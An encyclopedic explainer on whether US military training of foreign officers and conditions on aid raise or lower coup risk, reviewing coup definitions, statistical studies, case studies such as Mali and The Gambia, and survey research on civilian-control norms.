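# Foreign military training, aid conditionality and coup risk

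## What counts as a coup, as training and as a condition

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt to seize power by people who already hold office or command inside the state. Most coup-makers are soldiers. Foreign governments influence coups mainly by training and supplying other countries' armed forces and by deciding whether aid continues after someone has seized power. *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (Savage and Caverley 2017) linked US training of foreign officers to roughly double the risk of a coup attempt. Other researchers found that coup-makers held elections far more often after the Cold War, when donors began to make aid depend on them. Both findings depend on what the researchers counted as a coup, as training or as a condition.

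### Coups, mutinies and civil wars

Most statistical work on coups now follows the definition in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011), which compared 14 earlier definitions before setting out its own. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting executive, whether or not it succeeds. The executive need not be elected, so soldiers who move against a junta are also attempting a coup.

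A coup attempt differs from a mutiny in its target and from a civil war in its perpetrators. When some Nepalese police officers revolted against their superiors over bad food rations, nobody challenged the prime minister, so Powell and Thyne classify the event as a mutiny. In a civil war, people with no tie to the government may do much of the fighting. In 1981 the FMLN, a rebel movement in El Salvador, launched an offensive and urged the army to defect, but no part of the government joined it, so the event was an insurgency. An event can count as a coup attempt with or without bloodshed. Most coup attempts are bloodless, though many have set off civil wars.

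Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup allows foreign support but excludes overthrow by foreign forces. Iran in 1953 counts because Iranians overthrew Prime Minister Mosaddeq, even if they would probably not have done so without the CIA. Uganda in 1979 does not, because the Tanzanian army itself drove out Idi Amin. The definition also excludes self-coups, in which leaders seize extra powers for themselves, and legal pressure, such as a general publicly advising a prime minister to resign.

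The count also excludes plots and rumours, because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression, and nobody can tell whether plotters arrested in time would have acted. This exclusion is sensible, but it means that if foreign training led to more plotting and the government caught every plotter, the coup statistics would not show the increase.

A coup attempt is usually counted as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 held power for three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the alternative is to guess at what the plotters wanted.

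A military-backed coup is a coup attempt that soldiers lead or in which they play a vital part. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962 and failed for lack of support in the army, so his was a coup attempt but not a military-backed one. The narrower category suits research on military training because soldiers are the people being trained, but it still covers very different events. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) separates coups "from above", by leading officers who already belong to the ruling circle, from coups "from below", by lower- and middle-ranking officers outside it.

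Some events are hard to classify. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niamey, the capital of Niger, fought forces loyal to the country's military government for much of a day. The defence ministry called this a "mutiny attempt", according to Xinhua's *Mutiny attempt in Niger's capital brought under control* (2026), and the Associated Press also called it a mutiny in ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026). But the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou treats it as a failed coup in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), and Powell and Thyne tentatively entered it in their dataset as a coup attempt the same day.

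The target is again the best guide to whether this was a coup attempt or a mutiny. The soldiers took comrades hostage at an air base, as mutineers might, but they also fought near the presidential palace. A garrison at Termit, also in Niger, had mutinied in 2025 over living conditions and short supplies, and had detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. That was a grave breach of command, but there is no sign that the garrison tried to remove the head of state. A government under attack has an obvious reason to call it a mutiny, so the government's label should not decide how the event is coded.

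### How rare coups are, and how to read the numbers

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded. That is seven or eight attempts a year worldwide. Africa had 169, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. The total depends a good deal on the definition. They checked 1,259 alleged coups one by one and rejected about 800, including 167 with no open attempt to take power and 153 that were rebel fighting.

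Most coup studies use the country-year, one country observed for one year, as their unit. A study that follows 150 countries for 40 years has 6,000 country-years, nearly all without a coup attempt. Caverley gave the raw shares from his and Savage's data in an interview in The Nation's *The Pentagon Has a Small Coup Problem*. A coup attempt occurred in 2.7% of country-years without US training (110 of 4,101) and in 5% of those with it.

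The figures are lower for a typical country. Savage writes in *Europe is training military forces in weak states* that US training is associated with a rise in coup risk from 1% to 2% in a given year. These figures are probably lower because they describe an average case, while the raw shares pool every country, and a few countries with repeated coups raise the average.

A rise in the yearly risk of a coup attempt from 1% to 2% is a doubling, but also an increase of only one percentage point. A country at 2% would still see no attempt in 98 years out of 100. Over ten years, if the risk stays constant, the chance of at least one attempt is about 10% for a country at 1% a year and about 18% for a country at 2%. Across a hundred countries and twenty years, one extra percentage point means about twenty additional coup attempts, provided that the training causes the difference. The same estimate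 can therefore matter little to an official deciding on one officer's course and quite a lot to a legislature deciding on the whole programme.

Researchers usually get such estimates from a logistic regression, a method for outcomes that either happen or do not. For every country-year they record whether a coup attempt took place, how much training the country received, and other facts that might matter, such as its income. The computer then finds the coefficients (the *b*'s below) that best fit the record:

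log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × training + *b*₂ × income + …

Here *p* is the probability of a coup attempt, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 2% means odds of 2 to 98. Dividing the second odds by the first gives an odds ratio of about 2.02, which corresponds to a coefficient *b*₁ of about 0.70. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that training and coups have no association, and one below 1 would mean that training is associated with fewer coups. For rare events, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of the probabilities, so "twice the odds" and "twice the risk" are interchangeable. The two ratios differ more for common events. With a starting probability of 50%, an odds ratio of 2.02 corresponds to an increase to only 67%.

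The equation includes income as a control variable because poor countries tend to have more coups and are also the ones that qualify for free training. Without it, researchers would mistake the effect of poverty for an effect of training. Controlling for income in effect lets them compare countries with similar incomes that received different amounts of training.

Statistical controls adjust only for factors that have been measured. If US officials send more trainers to armies they already consider restless, and no variable captures that restlessness, the estimate will mix the effect of training with the coup risk officials had already foreseen. Coups are also rare, so a few more or fewer can change the result. A "statistically significant" result is one that would seldom occur by chance if there were no true association. Statistical significance does not show whether the effect is large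 or what caused it.

### US training of foreign soldiers

Foreign military training is instruction that one state gives to members of another state's armed forces. It gives trainees lasting human capital in the form of skills, prestige and personal ties. The United States runs many such programmes, and three recur in research on coups.

The first is International Military Education and Training (IMET), a grant programme that pays for foreign officers' courses, mostly alongside American students at US military schools. *International Military Education and Training* (Cope 1995), an assessment for the US National Defense University, traces the programme's history. Congress created IMET in 1976 for countries that could not afford to buy US training. Its stated purposes were to improve relations with foreign countries and to help those countries make better use of their own resources, including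 American equipment. Congress added awareness of human rights to these aims in 1978, and democracy and civilian control of the military in 1991. The programme rests on a belief that many of the trainees will rise to the top of their armed forces and perhaps their governments. IMET is therefore meant to reach officers who may later be in a position to lead or stop a coup.

By Cope's figures, the programme taught more than 98,000 students between 1976 and 1994. Its budget was $28.75 million in 1976 and $22.25 million in 1994. It is now much larger in cash terms, with Congress providing $119.15 million in each of the fiscal years 2025 and 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). The Trump administration requested $95 million for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, a cut of a fifth. The House of Representatives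 voted in July to keep the $119.15 million, and a stopgap law funds the government largely at the 2026 level until 11 December 2026. Foreign Military Financing, which provides grants for weapons and other military purchases, came to about $6.2 billion in 2026, some fifty times as much.

IMET money is an imperfect measure of American training because richer countries buy places on the same courses through the US arms-sales system. Cope found that these countries sent more than half of the Army's foreign students and over 80% of the Navy's and Air Force's. A study that counts only IMET students will record a country that pays for its own training as having none.

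The second programme is the Combating Terrorism Fellowship Program, which Congress authorised in the defence act for fiscal year 2004 to educate foreign officers and security officials in counterterrorism. Congress later added irregular warfare to its remit and renamed it the Regional Defense Combating Terrorism and Irregular Warfare Fellowship Program. The Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) lists $14.5 million for the programme in fiscal year 2026 and a request for $30.4 million for 2027. The department's total request for work with foreign forces is $4.3 billion, most of it for equipment, exercises and operations and very little for classroom teaching.

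The third, the School of the Americas, was a US Army school that taught Latin American soldiers in Spanish, partly with IMET money. It closed in 2000, and the Western Hemisphere Institute for Security Cooperation (WHINSEC), in Georgia, replaced it in 2001. By law, the institute must teach within the context of democratic principles and promote respect for human rights. WHINSEC's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2024* lists 698 foreign students, 516 of them from Colombia. Nearly half were cadets on a short leadership course, so a count of "foreign officers trained" can include many people who will not command anything for years.

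### Conditions on aid, and the plotter's calculation

Aid conditionality means giving, withholding or restoring aid according to how the recipient behaves. In research on coups, that behaviour is usually whether the people who seized power hold elections. Savage notes that the United States often cuts off aid to militaries that launch coups. Because a cut punishes a coup that has already happened, it can prevent one only if plotters expect the cut and care about the money.

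How much giving or cutting aid matters also depends on whether the aid is fungible, meaning that the recipient can divert it to another use. If a donor pays for $10 million of army trucks that the government would have bought anyway, the government can spend its own $10 million on something else, such as higher pay for the presidential guard. Raising the guard's pay is a form of coup-proofing, which means taking steps to make a coup harder. An officer's skill is not fungible in this sense, because the president cannot transfer it to the guard.

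A simple calculation brings training and conditions into one frame. Suppose that plotters put a value on each outcome, on a scale where a failed coup is worth 0 and the best result they can imagine is worth 1. They attempt a coup when

chance of success × worth of success > worth of leaving things as they are.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that plotters have a 0.5 chance of success, value success at 0.8 and value the status quo at 0.45. Multiplying the chance of success by its value gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, which is slightly below 0.45, so they do not attempt a coup. With the other two numbers unchanged, they would act if their chance of success rose above about 0.56, or if the value of the status quo fell below 0.40.

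Training mainly affects a coup's chance of success, while conditions on aid mainly affect the value of success, because a junta without foreign money gains less from holding power. Niger in August 2026 illustrates two of these terms. Some of the rebels came from the areas with the heaviest jihadist violence, where soldiers were dying in large numbers, so the status quo was worth little to them. Their chance of success fell when Russia's Africa Corps, a force of perhaps 200 to 300 that mainly protects the junta, joined the fight on the ground and from the air, analysts told the Associated Press.

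This simplified calculation treats a group of nervous conspirators as one calm decision-maker and gives exile and execution the same value, 0. It also uses the plotters' own estimate of their chance of success, which may be wrong. Historically, about half of coup attempts succeed, close to the 0.5 above, but the people who went ahead were presumably those who thought their chances were good, so the average discontented officer probably has a lower chance.

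An AI force here means military units in which AI systems do most of the planning, commanding or weapons control. Its vendor is the company that trains, supplies or hosts those systems, and may well be foreign. No data exist on coups by or with such forces, so any claim about them is an inference from human armies. The finding on training might carry over because a vendor, like a foreign staff college, adds to what an army can do, and whoever controls the AI systems in a crisis has a better chance of success. It might not carry over because officers also bring home ambitions and friendships, and a delivered AI system may have nothing equivalent. The finding on aid conditions might matter because a vendor, or the government that regulates it, may be able to suspend the systems remotely. Cutting aid makes a junta poorer over months, whereas suspending the systems could weaken a coup while it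 was still under way.

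## Training as a resource only the army holds

Savage and Caverley reported that coup attempts are more common where the United States trains officers. Their proposed explanation depends on a difference between training and other military aid.

In their argument, foreign courses increase an army's human capital, which stays with the soldiers who took the courses. The government cannot divert it to coup-proofing, as it can with money. They argue that the army therefore gains power over the government, which makes a coup more likely.

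Courses differ in how much human capital they add. IMET ranges from a few weeks in the trainee's own country to a year in the United States. Seymour and McLauchlin (2020), in *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?*, point out that many training activities last only days and reach a handful of soldiers. The human capital argument is more plausible for a year at a well-known staff college than for a week on a rifle range.

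The claim that governments cannot divert training rests partly on its low cost. Before Mali's 2012 coup, training made up less than 0.5% of US aid to the country. Even if the Malian government had planned to buy the same courses itself, the saving would have paid for very little coup-proofing. A better-trained army might also let a government cut its military budget and spend the difference on a loyal guard, but Savage and Caverley expect newly trained commanders to resist the cut. This is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence.

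A government can still assign or dismiss a foreign-trained officer, but it cannot separate his skills from him or his loyalties. Lamin Sanneh, a Gambian lieutenant colonel, earned a master's degree at the US National Defense University and returned to command the personal security force of the country's dictator, Yahya Jammeh. Jammeh later purged him from the army.

In a 2022 essay for the CDA Institute, the political scientist Adam Scharpf writes that rulers who accept a lot of training often install safeguards that undercut it, as Nouri al-Maliki did in Iraq. How much power an army gains therefore depends on the government's response as well as on the training itself.

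### How a course could help a coup

One way training can lead to coups is by making plotters more competent. They need small units that can take a palace and a radio station quickly, communicate securely, hold their fire and carry on when orders stop arriving. Infantry courses teach much of this. Plotters rarely need many tanks or aircraft, and they usually have enough rifles. Most coups are improvised and badly run, so a modest gain in skill may decide one. Saddam Hussein seems to have seen this danger. During his war with Iran, he accepted large quantities of advanced weapons but refused to send soldiers abroad to learn how to use them.

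Training may also protect officers from punishment. A government with few well-trained officers cannot quickly replace them, so it may forgive disloyalty it would punish in others. The United States also has reasons to be lenient towards officers who know its methods and can work with its forces. Savage and Caverley cite Egypt, where the army's close American ties apparently contributed to US support for removing President Hosni Mubarak.

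The third route is prestige and trust, which help a small group win over the rest of the army. Most commanders stay out of the first hours of a coup and wait to see who will win, because they do not want to fight fellow soldiers or end up on the losing side. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others will do.

Suppose a battalion commander prefers the present government. He values backing the government and winning at 1, backing the coup and winning at 0.7, and losing with either side at 0. If he believes the coup will succeed with probability *q*, backing the coup is worth 0.7 × *q* to him and backing the government is worth 1 − *q*. He will join the coup once *q* exceeds about 0.59, even though he prefers the government.

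Coup plotters gain a great deal by making their success look certain, which is easier for an officer whom others admire. When two officers competed for power in Burkina Faso in 2014, the army backed Isaac Zida, who was less senior but had trained in the United States. Trust matters earlier, while the plot is still secret and one informer could ruin it.

The plotters in the earlier example had a 0.5 chance of success and valued success at 0.8. Their attempt was worth 0.40 to them, less than the 0.45 they put on the status quo, so they did nothing. If training raises their chance of success to 0.6, the attempt is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and they go ahead. To deter them again, the government would have to raise the value of the status quo above 0.48, perhaps through better pay or faster promotion. Unlike a cash grant, a training course would not help the government fund this.

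Expected leniency can change the same decision without any gain in skill. The illustration gave a failed coup a value of 0, but if plotters expect a pardon, failure might be worth 0.2, and the attempt is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. In both versions, training changes the decision only for officers who were already close to acting. An officer who values the status quo at 0.6 does not attempt a coup in either version, which helps explain why coups can remain rare even where training has raised the risk.

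### Mali, The Gambia, Guinea and Thailand

Captain Amadou Sanogo, who overthrew Mali's elected government in March 2012, had learned English in Texas, studied intelligence in Arizona, worked with marines in Virginia and taken the basic infantry officer course in Georgia. Back in Mali he taught English on his base, where the soldiers came to know and like him. When they mutinied, he took charge and led them in seizing power. In an interview that The Nation quotes, he later said of his time in America, "I tried to put all the things I learned there into practice here."

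Mali is good evidence for the prestige route. Sanogo wore a US Marine Corps badge he had no right to wear, and the anthropologist Bruce Whitehouse argued that it showed he had access to power abroad. But in *The Force of Action*, a study of Malian media reports, Whitehouse also traced Sanogo's appeal to local ideas of heroism, power and destiny. The soldiers also had their own motive. According to the Danish research institute DIIS, the younger officers were angry at being used as cannon fodder against jihadists and Tuareg rebels. Training therefore hardly explains the mutiny, though it may explain why Sanogo came to lead it.

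American training did not save Sanogo from punishment either. The United States suspended IMET for Mali for a year. Sanogo fought off a counter-coup, gave up his informal power about a year later under domestic and foreign pressure, and soon faced charges of kidnapping and murdering rivals in the army.

In The Gambia in 1994, four junior officers took power, three of whom had attended officer training in the United States in 1990 and 1991. This fits the idea that shared training can bind a small group of plotters, although officers in such a small army might have known and trusted each other anyway. The new junta promised Gambians "probity" and "accountability", terms used by the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Savage and Caverley take this as a sign that foreign-trained soldiers know how to make a coup acceptable to outsiders, but the officers could have learned those terms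 in Banjul.

Sanneh's attempt against Jammeh twenty years later failed, although he had far more education. He planned it from exile with a few members of the Gambian diaspora, and his six-page strategy was full of Pentagon terms such as "centers of gravity". He no longer held any post in the Gambian state, so the attempt does not fit the usual definition of a coup well. His failure suggests that planning skills are of little use to a plotter who has left the army and lost access to the colleagues he would need to win over.

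Guinea's 2008 coup shows how training can help plotters keep a secret. Within hours of the president's death, four officers who had trained in Germany launched their attempt, speaking German among themselves so that others would not understand. Their leader, Captain Moussa Dadis Camara, wore a German paratrooper's red beret. But the training did not create their opportunity, which came when the president's death left the state without a leader. The statistics also cover this case only partly, because they count American courses and not German ones.

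The best example of leniency is Thailand's treatment of the Young Turks, a faction led by US-trained officers that attempted a coup in 1981 and failed. Fifty-two of them spent five weeks in detention, took part in an apology ceremony and then rejoined the army. But the group's bonds may have come from Thailand's Chulachomklao military academy rather than from foreign training. Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster note in *Pitfalls of Professionalism?* that the core plotters had been classmates there. The government may also have pardoned them because they had powerful friends, or because punishing so many officers would have split the army.

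Böhmelt and colleagues found that, worldwide from 1950 to 2004, countries with a military academy had a yearly coup risk about 1.8 percentage points higher than countries without one. The difference was mostly in non-democracies. This supports the idea that shared schooling helps officers to plot. Some coups that appear to result from foreign training may therefore owe more to domestic academies, which Savage and Caverley did not control for.

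Researchers found all these cases by starting with a coup and checking whether the plotters had trained abroad. The cases show how foreign training might help plotters, but not whether it makes coups more common. To find that out, researchers also need to study the many countries that sent officers abroad for training and had no coup.

### Coups and training in 189 countries

Savage and Caverley studied 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. They used IMET as their main measure of training, partly because its courses stress human rights and civilian control of the military, and other researchers expect such teaching to reduce coups. Savage and Caverley reasoned that if IMET was still associated with more coups, programmes with less of this teaching should show an even stronger association.

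They measured training in several ways: whether a country received any, how many students it sent in a year or over five years, and how much the United States spent on them. They took logarithms of the student numbers, so a rise from 10 students to 20 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 200. In some models they also counted counterterrorism fellows, whose programme started in 2002. That programme accepted officers from rich countries such as Japan and Australia, which could not receive IMET, so the combined measure is less closely tied to poverty.

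To identify coup attempts, they combined Powell and Thyne's data with a list from the Center for Systemic Peace, a research organisation, and kept only the military-backed attempts, which occurred in 286 country-years. They compared training in one year with coup attempts in the next so that the training came first.

In the simplest comparison, a coup attempt occurred in 5.3% of country-years with training in the previous year and 2.7% of those without. The counts in The Nation, 165 attempts in 3,274 trained country-years, give 5.0% for the first figure, as mentioned earlier. The published 5.3% may come from dividing 165 by the 3,109 trained country-years without an attempt. Trained country-years made up about 44% of the total and had 60% of the attempts.

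Because the two groups differ in more than training, the regressions control for income, economic growth, oil revenue, democracy, the age of the regime, civil war, terrorist attacks and the time since the last coup. They also control for the size of the army, spending per soldier, other foreign aid, how often the country votes with the United States at the United Nations, and how far the government has split its ground forces into rival units.

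Many countries do not publish all these figures, and the gaps are often in the poor states where coups are most likely, so dropping every incomplete country-year would distort the sample. Savage and Caverley instead used multiple imputation, which fills each gap with plausible values based on patterns in the rest of the data. They filled the gaps several times, analysed each completed dataset and combined the results, so that the final estimate reflects uncertainty about the missing values.

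They also used matching, which pairs each country-year that had training with a similar one that had none and compares how often coups followed. Matching makes the result less dependent on the exact form of the regression equation, but, as they acknowledge, it does not remove the influence of unmeasured factors.

Every measure of training was significantly associated with military-backed coup attempts. The predicted risk of an attempt was roughly twice as high at the 75th percentile of training as at the 25th. The yearly risk of a successful coup rose by about 0.8 percentage points, or around 150%, which implies an increase from roughly 0.5% to 1.3%.

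The raw counts only weakly support the idea that training makes an attempt more likely to succeed. In countries with training, 72 of the 165 attempts succeeded, or 44%. *Training the Man on Horseback* (War on the Rocks, 2017), Savage and Caverley's summary for general readers, reports that these made up almost two-thirds of all successes, so the success rate elsewhere must have been around 35%. A gap of that size in 275 attempts could easily arise by chance. The theory also does not firmly predict a higher success rate, because more confident officers may attempt riskier coups.

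US military aid other than training had a slightly negative association with coup attempts, which was not statistically significant, and foreign aid in general also made little difference. The argument predicts this if governments can turn money and equipment into coup-proofing, but nobody traced the money to show that they did. The results are more useful as evidence against the explanation that training went with coups only because poor or troubled countries receive more help of every kind. If that were so, other aid should probably have shown the same pattern as training.

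Training also had no association with coup attempts that lacked military backing. This is a check on the main result, because general instability should encourage civilian plotters as well as soldiers, whereas training should help only the soldiers. But 286 of the country-years with coup attempts, or 89%, had military-backed attempts, which leaves only about 35 of the other kind. With so few, the analysis could have missed a real association.

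The main association between training and coup risk holds in democracies too. It is smaller there, but according to the journal article, not much should be read into the difference. The association also appears during and after the Cold War, according to War on the Rocks, so American support for friendly coups against left-wing governments before 1990 cannot explain all of it.

### Other explanations for the association

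Savage and Caverley consider it implausible that the association runs the other way, with the danger of a coup attracting more training. US law requires the government to cut off IMET when soldiers overthrow an elected government, and Washington often suspends it after other coups. A recent coup is among the best predictors of another, so these cuts remove training from the countries most at risk. In their data, countries that had gone longer without a coup received more training. If they are right, the true effect could be larger than the estimate.

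Their reply addresses past coups better than expected ones. The Canadian Network for Strategic Analysis' *Rethinking the Impact of US Military Training on Coups* argues that much training goes to fragile countries in order to improve civilian control. If officials sent more courses because they expected trouble, the time since the last coup would not show it.

The reply is also weaker for Latin America during the Cold War. In *Why Governments Have Their Troops Trained Abroad*, Scharpf (2020) used more than 60,700 course records from the School of the Americas, covering 1946 to 2004, to show that attendance rose sharply just after military regimes replaced democracies. Training therefore followed one coup and could have preceded the next without causing it. Controlling for the time since the last coup should remove much of this problem, but American policy does not always steer training away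 from countries with recent coups.

Alternatively, IMET may select officers who would have plotted anyway, since it looks for people with leadership potential, who are probably also more likely to lead a coup. Savage and Caverley answer that they compared countries rather than officers. Washington sets each country's quota according to its own interests, and the recipient government chooses most of the trainees, so an army does not receive more places for having unusually ambitious officers. If the courses picked out future plotters without changing them, countries with more places should not have more coups.

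This is their best reply, but the data show only that a country sent officers for training, not that those officers joined the coup. The figures therefore cannot establish The Nation's claim, which attributes the 72 successful coups to American trainees. Scharpf notes in his CDA Institute essay that researchers often do not know who attended the courses or what became of them. Savage has since adopted part of this criticism. In *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, Scharpf and Savage (2025) fault earlier work for relying on national totals and focusing too much on coups.

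A foreign course on a coup leader's record does not show that the course contributed to the coup, because many officers take such courses as a normal part of their careers. If three in five colonels in an army have taken one, about three in five of its coup leaders will have done so even if the courses have no effect. Seymour and McLauchlin make this point about Mali's 2020 coup. Its leader, Assimi Goïta, had trained with American special forces and attended courses in Florida and Germany. Two colleagues had reportedly just returned from a military college in Moscow, and several plotters had trained in France or Germany. It would be hard to say which country's training was responsible. Seymour and McLauchlin also found no association between training and coups across US training programmes.

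Poverty could also produce both training and coups. So could a recent transition to democracy, since the United States rewards new democracies with aid and their armies often try to overthrow them. Savage and Caverley control for income, growth and democracy, and the different result for other military aid further supports their argument. They also argue that the factors behind IMET decisions are few, known and measurable. This is their weakest reply, because officials allocate places partly on private judgements about which armies are useful, troubled or worth courting, and no dataset records those judgements.

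Almost every eligible country accepts training, which is puzzling if it endangers governments. Savage and Caverley suggest that rulers may misjudge the danger. The army knows more than rulers do about foreign threats and can exaggerate them, and rulers may know that training makes a coup easier without knowing by how much. Savage and Caverley also note that coups are rare, while training brings help against enemies and closer ties with Washington. If the most vulnerable governments did refuse training, the association between training and coups would look weaker than it really is.

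Ignorance of the coup risk is not a very convincing explanation for why governments send soldiers to train abroad. As president of Bolivia, Evo Morales was worried enough about American influence on his officers to open his own "anti-imperialist" military school. Scharpf argues that governments generally know the risk and accept it in exchange for something they want. In his data, governments whose foreign policy was closer to Washington's were more likely to send any soldiers to the School of the Americas. Brazil's military rulers were already firm allies of the United States, yet almost every new president sent soldiers soon after taking office, apparently to reassure it. Governments also sent more soldiers when guerrillas attacked, adding almost 60 courses a year, but they did not do so in response to strikes, riots or conventional wars.

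This gives a better account of why rulers accept the danger, but it also points to another common cause of training and coups. An insurgency leads a government to ask for more training, and it can also turn soldiers against the government, as it did in Mali. Savage and Caverley control for civil war and terrorist attacks, which should capture most serious conflicts. Scharpf's broader measure includes any sabotage or armed activity by irregular forces. Some of the association between training and coups may therefore come from smaller insurgencies that Savage and Caverley's controls do not fully capture.

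## Training as a lesson in civilian control

Supporters of American officer training expect it to prevent coups. They reason that a foreign officer who sees generals take orders from civilians at a US staff college will go home believing his own army should do the same. In early 2011, an essay for the Hoover Institution called International Military Education and Training (IMET) one of America's most cost-effective forms of soft power. It also praised the armies of Tunisia and Egypt for standing with their fellow citizens, but in 2013 the Egyptian army seized power from an elected government.

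The argument concerns norms, meaning shared rules about how someone in a given role ought to behave. It has four premises:

1. Officers meet the norm of civilian control during their training.
2. They adopt it, and do not merely learn that Americans hold it.
3. They keep it after they return to their own army.
4. They act on it in a crisis, when doing so may cost them something.

Savage and Caverley think any such effect is weak compared with the skills and prestige that officers also gain from training. But the same officer could experience both effects, becoming better able to carry out a coup and less willing to try. In the earlier example, training raised the value of an attempt from 0.40 to 0.48, just above the 0.45 that the plotters assigned to the status quo. If the same course also made them reluctant to break the rules, and that reluctance lowered the value of an attempt by more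 than 0.03, they would still not act. Studies that compare countries can measure only the sum of the two effects.

### Why studies of whole countries disagree

In *US Professional Military Education and Democratization Abroad* (2010), Tomislav Ruby and Douglas Gibler argued that foreign officers learn about civilian control in class and absorb more of it by living in the United States. According to Grewal's review of this research in *Norm Diffusion through US Military Training in Tunisia* (2022), they found that US military education was associated with a lower likelihood of a coup, as its supporters hope. Savage and Caverley later found a doubling of the risk.

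The two pairs of researchers counted different students. Ruby and Gibler counted only those on the two most senior grades of course, most of whom were paid for by their own governments. Savage and Caverley counted IMET students of every grade and left out those whose governments paid. Captain Sanogo, who took the basic infantry officer course before his coup in Mali, therefore belongs only in Savage and Caverley's count, while a colonel whose government bought him a place at a US war college belongs only in Ruby and Gibler's.

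Senior education may therefore teach restraint, while junior courses mostly teach tactics. But governments that can afford to buy places also tend to run richer and more settled countries, where coups are rare. Controlling for income removes only part of that difference, because these countries also differ in other ways, such as how far people trust the courts. Governments also have good reason to send colonels they already trust, and a colonel with a good chance of becoming a general has more to lose from a failed coup than a captain does. Ruby and Gibler's result is evidence against a general claim that American training causes coups, but weaker evidence that the lessons in civilian control prevented any.

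Carol Atkinson's *Constructivist Implications of Material Power* (2006) covers 1972 to 2000 and finds that countries that sent officers to the United States under IMET later scored higher on the Polity index, which rates governments from autocracy to democracy. According to Grewal, she later found a similar association between training and respect for human rights, which other researchers confirmed. However, many countries became democracies in those decades for reasons unrelated to officer training, and Washington tends to reward new democracies with places on its courses. A higher democracy score also does not mean a lower coup risk, because new democracies score well but remain fragile. Atkinson's result and the finding of a doubled coup risk could therefore both be correct.

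Supporters also have evidence from Africa, where US training on average reduced both military involvement in politics and human rights violations, according to Seymour and McLauchlin's account of *Exporting Might and Right*, a dissertation by the political scientist Renanah Miles Joyce. An encyclopedia article, *Foreign Military Training and Coups d'État*, attributes the field's conflicting results partly to imprecise theories and partly to researchers' failure to separate different donors and political settings. Surveys and interviews with soldiers avoid some of these problems because researchers can use them to test the premises one at a time.

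### What officers meet on a course

The premise that officers encounter the norm of civilian control in training is mostly sound. Since 2017, US law has required every programme that builds up a foreign force to include some teaching on human rights, the law of armed conflict and civilian control. *Mixed Messages* (Joyce 2021) counts 62 countries where civilian control and human rights were a primary aim of American training in 2018.

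The amount of teaching varies. African counterterrorism units may spend up to a week on human rights, taught in connection with choosing targets. In Liberia, whose army the United States rebuilt from nothing after the civil war ended in 2003, the first 105 recruits had three weeks on the laws of war, human rights and relations between soldiers and civilians. The State Department then told the contractor to cut the course to save money. It is also unclear what a graduate should have learned. The United States has no working definition of military professionalism, according to *Measuring Military Professionalism in Partner Nations*, although it spends heavily on making foreign armies more professional.

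Foreign officers also learn from what their American classmates do, which may differ from what the lecturers teach. Grewal notes that American officers have become more political. The share who identified with neither major party fell from about 55% in a 1976 survey to 26% by 1996. Former officers also often hold high office in the United States. Since the Second World War, 70% of US defence secretaries have been former commissioned officers, compared with 23% of French defence ministers. Soldiers in the French army, whose old nickname is "the Great Mute", are not allowed to join political parties.

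Grewal used this contrast to study what trainees learn abroad. Tunisia sends its officers almost exclusively to France and the United States, so he could compare the two groups. In 2016 he surveyed 72 retired officers, nearly all of them colonels or colonel-majors, a Tunisian rank just above colonel. Thirty-nine had studied in the United States and 32 only in France. In 2018 he used Facebook advertisements to reach 253 people who said they were serving or had served, including 28 with American training and 19 with French training.

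In both surveys, US-trained respondents were more supportive of soldiers voting and of retired officers taking political posts. After controls for rank, region and political views, the gap on a five-point scale was about 0.7 points among the retired officers and a little over one point in the Facebook sample. Support was low overall. Only 4% of the retired officers wanted one of their own as defence minister, so on that question the US-trained officers must have differed from the others mostly in how strongly they disagreed.

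The samples are small, and nobody could check whether the Facebook respondents were really soldiers. Grewal's interviews suggest that American training did not attract officers who were already more political. The army usually sent officers wherever a place in their specialty was free, and those with a choice went by language. The two groups also gave similar answers where American and French practice are alike, for example on whether the president should appoint a single chief of staff for all the armed forces. One colonel-major said that his American classmates could vote for either party, and that he came home wanting Tunisia to be like the United States.

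None of this amounts to support for coups, as Grewal says. Some of the US-trained officers he met had founded a political party, Helmou Tounes, and run unsuccessfully for parliament in 2019. Opponents of coups should want ambitious officers to seek power through elections. But the study shows that an army cannot count on its officers to adopt only the approved part of a foreign model.

### Whether officers adopt the norm and keep it

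Surveys at the end of a course provide only weak evidence that officers have accepted civilian control. Atkinson surveyed 244 foreign officers finishing exchanges in the United States and found that they left with a better opinion of the country and a greater understanding of its values. But an officer can understand civilian control without thinking that it suits his own country, and officers about to leave have reason to be polite about their hosts. Savage and Caverley point to Pakistan's Zia-ul-Haq and Egypt's Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who both enjoyed their time in the United States and later led coups. Sisi had studied at the US Army War College, so senior courses do not always work either.

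In Grewal's second survey, French-trained respondents did not support democracy measurably more than those who had trained only in Tunisia, and US-trained respondents did not differ from the French-trained ones. So few respondents had trained abroad that the survey could easily have missed a modest effect, but it shows no sign of a large one.

More time in training seems to help. Ratner's *How to Train Your Dragon, Part I* describes a survey in which Bell found that American cadets grew more committed to protecting civilians in war, while civilian students' views did not change during college. The largest change appeared to require four years at a military academy, largely cut off from civilian life. Most foreign students take far shorter courses and arrive as adults with careers in another army.

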